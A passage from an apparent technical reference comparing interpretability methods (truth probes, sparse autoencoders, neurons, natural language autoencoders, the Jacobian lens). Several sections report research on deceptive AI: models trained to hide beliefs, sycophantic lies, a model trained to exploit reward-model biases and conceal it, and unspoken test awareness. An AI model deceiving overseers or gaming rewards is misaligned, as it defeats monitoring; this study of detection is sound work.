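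This repair depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both vectors across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10 percent. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each vector accounted for about a third. By the middle layers $t_G$ dominated, and the same probes transferred well. So the two vectors explain the negation failure, but the balance between them changes as the model processes the text. A researcher whose probe is inverted can try later layers as well as adding negations to the training set.

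### How far truth probes transfer

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder while keeping the subject the same. A probe trained on single facts about cities transferred well to negations and pairs of facts, but poorly to statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the study didn't test whether they could answer these questions, so some of the failures may have occurred because the models couldn't.

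The direction also depends on the prompt. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact gave a direction almost at right angles to the one from the bare statement. Instructions like this one also improved some transfer, and with them, probes trained on sums with one operation classified the simple facts perfectly.

Surrounding text also affects probe readings. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that probes respond, as they should, to earlier sentences that support or contradict a statement, but often also to context that shouldn't matter. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that added context usually moves true and false statements further apart, and that relevant context usually changes the direction more than random context does.

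*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. A direction that arises this way may partly represent how reliable the surrounding text is.

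*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the widest transfer study. Its main dataset covers definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote all but the ethics statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these five kinds of statement worked well on the others. But the probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

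They also did poorly when the user had asked for dishonest statements, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on this test and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score near 1, so a score near 0.5 suggests that a probe tracks neither.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging in generality from one that covers all domains to some that work in only one domain. The evidence for a general direction is limited, because a sum of separate directions, one for each domain, could also work in all of them. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be such a sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers when added to its activations, while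 the general one slightly reduced it.

They also found a measure that almost perfectly tracks how well a probe for domain A works on domain B:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\, \sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. It explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It is therefore a better way to compare two probes, but it can't tell us in advance how a probe will do in a new domain, because we need labels from that domain to train $w_B$.

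Chat training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A monitor for a chatbot therefore needs sycophantic lies among its training texts, and testing it on the base model could give a misleadingly good result.

### What "the model has a truth direction" can mean

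The claim is well supported if it means that, at a given layer and with a given kind of prompt, true and false statements of simple fact differ along a direction that carries over to new topics. That direction is not unique, since whole cones of directions can change a model's true-or-false answers, and it does not cover every kind of statement, given the failures on counting and sycophancy. There may also be more than two classes to separate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions, and train a probe with more than two classes.

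On a stronger reading, the direction represents what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about truth, the model must use that information, and the representation must be able to be wrong. Truth probes meet the first condition for simple facts, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence for the second. Their datasets can't test the third, because they contain only statements that the models almost certainly get right. Testing it requires statements that the model gets wrong, such as a misconception learned from its training data. A probe for belief should score the misconception as true, while a probe for truth should score it as false.

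*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests belief more directly, using 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. The hidden beliefs appear in the models' written reasoning and carry over to new tasks. Across 31 ordinary models told to lie, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A separate model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

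A truth direction can also miss deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, if a seller says a car "passed its last inspection" but omits that the inspection was six years ago, a perfect truth probe would correctly mark the statement as true.

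## How it compares with other probes, sparse autoencoders, neurons and prompting

The methods so far start with a concept that a researcher has named and texts written to express it. Sparse autoencoders and single neurons instead divide a model's activity into thousands of unlabeled pieces, which someone names afterwards. A researcher can also ignore the activations and ask a language model whether a text expresses the concept.

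### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLPs, seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An SAE looks for cleaner units by rewriting each activation $h$ as a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilding the activation from that list:

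$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few features. An SAE may have 16,000 features or a million, but only a few dozen or a few hundred are active on a typical token. Each feature has one vector for reading it from an activation (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and another for adding it to an activation (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$).

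Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so their features start without names. Another language model then writes a short description of each feature, based on the passages where the feature is most active. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions for several open models. Anthropic (2024) scaled sparse autoencoders from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time, in eight months.

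### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of those models' SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

The other methods got 144 training texts per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contained the concept by answering instructions in a way that brought it in. The other half were the Gemma model's own replies to unrelated instructions. The roughly 72 test texts per concept also included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

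To test steering, Wu and colleagues added the concept's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three measures: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any measure gets 0 overall. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the rest to measure the score.

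For prompting, the judge model rated whether each test text contained the concept. In the steering test, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and this prompt went before the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
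| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top three detection scores don't differ significantly. The texts were also fairly easy to classify, since the word-count classifier mentioned earlier reached 0.914.

The dataset's design probably widened the gap between SAEs and trained methods. GPT-4o mini wrote all the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote all those without it, so a trained method could learn to distinguish the two models' writing. That would help on the test's ordinary negatives, but not on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o mini also wrote. An SAE feature chosen by its description doesn't have this advantage. Some of the improvement from choosing a feature with the training texts could also come from distinguishing the two models' writing.

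A mismatch between the model the SAEs were trained on and the model they were tested on doesn't explain their low score. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the version without chat training, which might have lowered the scores. But the SAEs for the 9B model had no such mismatch, and they scored lower than the 2B ones (0.63 and 0.66, against 0.74 and 0.76).

A monitor has to find rare cases, so Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives, so that about 1 percent of the texts contained the concept. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases caught. At the earlier layer of the 2B model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE feature. The SAE feature's F1 fell more even though a sparse feature should in theory suit a rare concept.

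### Why the two rankings differ

The linear probe and the difference of means used the same texts and detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. The two-dimensional example in the section on computing directions suggests that this is because a probe's weights also cancel out other variation, which helps with detection but not with steering.

Choosing an SAE feature by how well it detected the concept raised the AUROC by 0.22 but slightly lowered the steering score. A good detection score is therefore a poor reason to pick a direction for steering, whatever method it came from. ReFT-r1 comes closest to doing well at both detection and steering because it trains one vector both to separate the two groups of texts and to make the model more likely to produce the texts with the concept.

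Prompting steered much better than the other methods, especially on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the 2B model to about 1.07 on the 9B model, while the difference of means stayed between 0.16 and 0.32 on both. Prompting is therefore the better choice for simply getting a model to write about a bridge or adopt a formal tone. But it can't replace steering as a test of whether the model uses a particular direction, because a prompt changes the activations in every direction at once.

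### 113 datasets and a quiver of arrows

AxBench used synthetic texts and one SAE feature per concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs under more favorable conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether a tweet is happy, and let each SAE probe combine many features. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B.

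To build an SAE probe, they ran the training texts through the SAE and kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. This is a difference of means computed on features instead of raw activations. They then trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They hoped a small set of meaningful features would give the probe less noise to fit, especially when the data was poor.

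The comparison simulates a practitioner who can try several methods but must choose one without seeing the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues call the set of methods a "quiver of arrows". It starts with five methods that use raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. For each dataset, they select the method with the best validation AUROC and evaluate it on the test set. They then add SAE probes and repeat the procedure.

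Having an extra probing method to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.91 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.89. A practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score would use the SAE probe and get 0.89 on the test, instead of the 0.91 they would have got with only logistic regression available.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

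- **Scarce data.** They reduced the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Imbalance.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted inputs.** They tested on eight sets of altered texts, such as translations or questions about cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. For label noise and shifted inputs, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

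An SAE feature for "living room" detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99 but reached only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active at all on the French phrase. By comparison, the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from multilingual stories transferred almost perfectly to a language left out of the set, though their concepts were broader than a phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a method look good. When SAE probes and baselines both used only the last token, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use every token and the baselines still used only the last. It fell to 8.7 percent once the baselines included attention probes.

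### What SAEs still have going for them

Poor descriptions account for some of the bad results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the published descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" that actually identified places in Italy, with an AUROC of 0.989. A benchmark that relies on the description would test that feature on the wrong concept.

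Better feature selection also helps, raising the AxBench score from 0.695 to 0.917. But it needs labelled texts, and anyone who has those can compute a difference of means in seconds. SAE probes may also improve with a different design. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which probes on all of an SAE's features, combined across tokens, beat probes on raw activations at safety-related tasks. However, the raw-activation probes used only one token, the same kind of weak baseline that had inflated the 19.6 percent figure. When real examples were scarce, Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam probes on SAE features were also the ones that kept improving as more synthetic emails were added.

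The best argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to name. A researcher who knows that a model sometimes misbehaves, but not why, can record its activations with and without the misbehaviour and list the features whose activity differs most. Contrast texts can't do this, because someone has to decide what to contrast.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this kind of search on flawed datasets. In one set of human and ChatGPT texts, a top feature responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature's predictions often differed from the labels, and a vote among three language models indicated that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this single feature was more accurate than logistic regression.

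The researchers later found that logistic regression could also expose both problems if someone read the texts where the probe's output was highest or furthest from the label. But they found the problems through the SAE first, and a list of separate features with descriptions is easier to search than a single score.

A search through 131,072 features will turn up about 131 unrelated ones if one unrelated feature in a thousand passes the threshold by chance. The researcher should therefore check the candidates on new texts, then test the best one as a hypothesis by writing texts that contrast the suspected concept with its absence. Wu and colleagues also see the two approaches as complementary.

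### Single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had earlier helped popularise the view that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. A neuron can respond to one thing with positive activations and to another with negative ones, and the essay treats each sign as a separate "pole". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

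Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing of concepts in neurons to growth, where a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an older image model, a famous neuron that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars turns out to respond to V-shapes.

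In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023, and found one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

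The main dispute is over what counts as a single-meaning neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata grants that the percentage depends on where one sets the cutoff, particularly for weak activations. The objection matters more than the percentage for building a detector, because a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" detects neither well, even if the two responses share a history.

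Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. A judge model given written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the passages where it didn't fire were random text. Hard negatives would be a better test, as they are for probes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

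Even if each neuron is clean, a model uses a great many at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs to stay within the same 2.9 percent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, since this test requires the model's predictions in general to stay almost the same.

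In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems to mix concepts because it fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

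This additive structure also connects neurons to the difference of means. Let $g_n$ be the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ the vector it adds. If we ignore rescaling, the difference of means at any layer is

$$d = \sum_n (\bar g_n^{+} - \bar g_n^{-})\, w_n + r$$

where the sum runs over all neurons up to that layer, and $r$ is the difference that comes from attention and from the tokens' starting lists. A researcher can therefore rank neurons by how much each contributes to $d$ and read the descriptions of the top ones. If a direction for deception gets most of its length from neurons for money and contracts, the training texts need more work.

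The formula also shows why concept directions are still needed even when neurons are clean. If a concept such as deception is a sum of many narrower ones, roughly as Cammarata expects, no single neuron would detect it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons chosen by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and the words they promote. These neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons between a fine-tuned model and its original also helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden, and the auditor didn't need to name the behaviours in advance.

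Choosing neurons by what they do avoids a problem that Cavus and colleagues had with a sparse probe for hallucination, which selected different neurons each time they refitted it. But labelled texts still give the better detector for a concept that a researcher can already name and illustrate.

### Nonlinear probes over several layers

A difference of means can miss a concept entirely if the concept isn't linear. Suppose one coordinate of an activation, $x$, is 2 or −2 with equal probability when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The average $x$ is 0 in both groups, so the difference of means has no component along $x$, even though $x$ determines whether the concept is present.

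Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a nonlinear predictor to find such directions. At each layer, they fit a function $f$ that predicts the label from the activation. They then compute how the prediction changes with each number in the activation, which is the gradient $\nabla f$, and average its products:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

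The top eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions that most affect the prediction. The method refits $f$ with distances measured according to $M$, so that these directions count for more, and repeats the process. In the example, $f = x^2/4$ predicts the label perfectly, its gradient is $(x/2, 0)$, and the top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, the direction that the difference of means missed. Finally, the method projects each layer's activations onto the directions found at that layer and trains another predictor on all the projections together.

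To see which part of this helps, we can compare how well four versions detect hallucinated answers on Llama 3.1 8B. The first test uses the same kind of question, and the second transfers directions from questions to more general text.

| Predictor | Same kind (accuracy) | Transferred (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| Nonlinear, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Linear, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% |
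| Nonlinear, all layers | 93.7% | 84.6% |

Combining layers accounts for most of the gain on transferred text. Once a linear method uses every layer, making it nonlinear adds less than a percentage point. If a probe falls short, it makes sense to try more layers first, which takes little extra work because the model already computes all of them. The nonlinear version is worth trying when a linear probe stays near chance on a concept that the model seems, from its behaviour, to represent.

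### Predicting activations from concepts

All these probes predict a concept from an activation. An encoding probe instead predicts the activation from a list of labelled properties. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, argue that this solves two problems. First, probe accuracies for different properties aren't comparable. If probes identify a speaker 94.5 percent of the time and a speech sound 70.3 percent of the time, we still can't tell which shapes a speech model's activations more. Second, a probe for grammatical category may succeed only because it can recognise the word.

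Shen and colleagues fit a ridge regression that predicts each activation from all the properties together, and measure the share of variance it leaves unexplained. They then drop one property and refit. The rise in the unexplained share is what that property contributes beyond the others. Grammar and vocabulary each made a unique contribution in both BERT, a text model, and wav2vec2, a speech model.

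To apply this to contrasting texts, suppose fear adds (1, 0) to the activation and night-time adds (0, 1). Of 100 stories, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only fear and 10 have only night-time. Night-time is present in 80 percent of the frightening stories and 20 percent of the others, so the difference of means for fear is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees from the true direction. Regressing the activations on both labels gives exactly (1, 0) for fear and (0, 1) for night-time.

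The two labels, fear and night, together explain all of the variance in this example. Dropping either one leaves 32 percent unexplained. Either label alone could account for the remaining 36 percent, because the two tend to occur together.

The regression works here because 20 of the stories have fear without night or night without fear. Without them, it couldn't separate the two any better than the other methods could. It also controls only for properties that someone has labelled, and Shen and colleagues stress that it can't show what the model uses. But when a language model writes the texts to a specification, labelling setting, genre, length and tone takes almost no extra work, so a researcher can easily add this check.

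### When asking is enough

On AxBench, a judge model that read the texts came within 0.013 of the best detection score without any training examples. A judge may be enough for sorting documents by topic or tone, and it handles a new concept as soon as someone describes it.

The judge did less well when the concept was rare. With about 1 percent of texts containing the concept, its F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the difference of means at the same layer of the 2B model as before. One likely reason is that the judge gave only whole-number scores from 0 to 2, which leaves few possible cut-offs. A judge with a finer scale might close some of the gap.

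Trained probes can also beat much larger models. When Beaglehole and colleagues prompted models to detect the hallucinated answers, GPT-4o was 65.2 percent accurate and Llama 3.1 8B was 60.0 percent accurate. Every linear probe on Llama's activations reached at least 92 percent on the same texts. But the probes were trained on labelled answers from the same benchmark, and the prompted models were not. Giving the prompted models some of those labelled answers would make the comparison fairer, and anyone who proposes a probe as a monitor should report that result.

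A judge that reads only the text can't detect whether the model under study represents the concept. Asking that model directly is least reliable for the concepts safety researchers care about most, such as deception, since a model that deceives its user may also deceive whoever questions it.

| Method | Needs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | A few dozen to a few hundred contrasting texts | A direction for a named concept, suited to steering and comparison | Concepts nobody named, and those that don't shift the average |
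| Linear probe | The same texts, and validation data to set the penalty | An accurate detector for similar texts | Often the direction that steers the model |
| Nonlinear probe over several layers | Labelled texts and more fitting | Concepts spread over layers or not linear | A single direction that is easy to interpret |
| SAE features | An SAE trained on the model, and descriptions of its features | Candidate concepts nobody named in advance | Concepts with no feature of their own or a wrong description |
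| Single neurons | Access to the weights, and descriptions of the neurons | Narrow building blocks, and changes due to fine-tuning | Broad concepts spread over many neurons |
| Encoding probe | Labels for the concept and for each suspected confound | What each property adds beyond the others | Confounds nobody labelled |
| Prompting | A description of the concept | Whether a text expresses the concept | What the model represents but doesn't write |

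## How it compares with methods that put activations into words

A researcher auditing a model often has a strange transcript but no concept to test. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. To use a probe on these transcripts, the researcher would have had to guess what the model was representing. Sparse autoencoders remove the need to guess, but their features form a fixed list and need descriptions of their own. Three methods from 2026 put an activation directly into words, so the researcher can read a description without choosing a concept first.

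### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. If $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

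$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression, and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, that share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

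This loss doesn't reward readable or true descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first fine-tuned both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code. But the summaries may have introduced a bias, because the researchers prompted Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text.

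On five tests where the researchers knew what information to expect, the descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. Classification accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't show that the descriptions reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

### Auditing Opus 4.6

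The audit gives better evidence. In one transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replies in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found some. The training data is a strong check because it doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

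In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate analysis that traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the answer supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for test awareness that the model didn't express. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the transcript if a grader found test awareness in any description. This flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Under this rule, even one false alarm per thousand descriptions would flag about 5 percent of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness, since on a blackmail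 test it found less than the model openly expressed.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and those on a matched control prompt. Measured awareness rose or fell with the steering on all six evaluations. But steering may have put the test direction into the activations that the verbalizer read, in which case the result mainly shows that the verbalizer can read that direction. The researchers also rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, which is a more independent check. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven rewritten evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

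Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score replies during training, and to hide this. Auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the motive without searching the training data, while sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help. However, the natural language autoencoder started from a copy of the altered model, and another trained at a later layer didn't reveal the motive.

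### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also true more often than those that didn't. Deleting a true claim tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

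All these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but there is no known correct answer against which to check a claim that the model suspects a trap. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something from the activation that the original model did not.

Omissions are harder to notice. A reconstruction that explains 70 percent of the variance leaves 30 percent unexplained, and mentioning a concept that barely changes the activation does little to reduce the loss. Later layers may still depend on that concept, because the directions with the most variance aren't always the ones a model uses.

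### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's vocabulary. For each token, the Jacobian lens finds a direction at each layer that makes the model more likely, on average, to say that token now or later.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in a final-layer activation changes when we slightly change each number in an earlier activation. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 prompts, over tokens $t$ where the change occurs, and over the same or later tokens $t'$ where its effect appears:

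$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The model's output matrix $W_U$ turns a final activation into a score for every token, so each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token. Suppose activations have two numbers and the score for "spider" is the first number of the final activation. If raising the first number at layer $\ell$ by 1 raises this score by 0.2 on average, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0.8, the direction for "spider" is (0.2, 0.8). Averaging over prompts separates a general readiness to output "spider" from the use of the concept in one particular text.

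We read an activation by scoring it against every token and listing the highest-scoring tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The swap experiments test whether the model uses such a concept. If the activation contains 3 units of the spider direction and 0.5 of the ant direction, the swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer then changes from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swaps gave the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the spider direction didn't work only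 because it contained some of the answer "8".

One swap can also change several answers. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. The swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of the 48 for numbers.

### What the lens adds to a difference of means, and what it misses

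Gurnee and colleagues also computed difference-of-means directions for the unstated concepts and split each into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping along it changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When the researchers held the lens part fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 percent. Most of a difference of means may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches a spoken answer.

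The remainder is still useful. A past-tense sentence raised the score of a difference-of-means probe for tense by six standard deviations, even with the lens part removed, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The model can also use a concept without the lens direction. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage with a question and replaced the lens direction for Spanish with the one for French at the question's tokens. The model named a French author when asked for one in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A monitor that relied on the lens could miss behaviour that has become automatic.

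The lens also works poorly for concepts that have no single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A list of tokens doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and some lists make no sense to a reader. The lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. *J-Lens*, a forum post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, which is much smaller and older than the large commercial models that Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied. They don't know how their results depend on model size.

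Their fix for longer words is a version of the method this reference describes. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers recorded the activations at the ends of the passages and used linear discriminant analysis, with a small penalty, to separate each word's passages from the rest.

A result called Stein's lemma explains why contrasting texts can stand in for a Jacobian. Let $g(h)$ be the probability that the next word is $w$, let $\mu_w$ be the average activation for that word, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance over all the passages. If activations were Gaussian, we would have

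$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[g(h)(h - \mu)] = P(w)\, \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu)$$

The left side is an average sensitivity like the one the lens measures, and the right side is a multiple of the discriminant direction without its penalty. Real activations aren't Gaussian, but the new directions still worked, about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. These directions sometimes show the final answer too early, before the intermediate steps.

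### An agent that looks up similar activations

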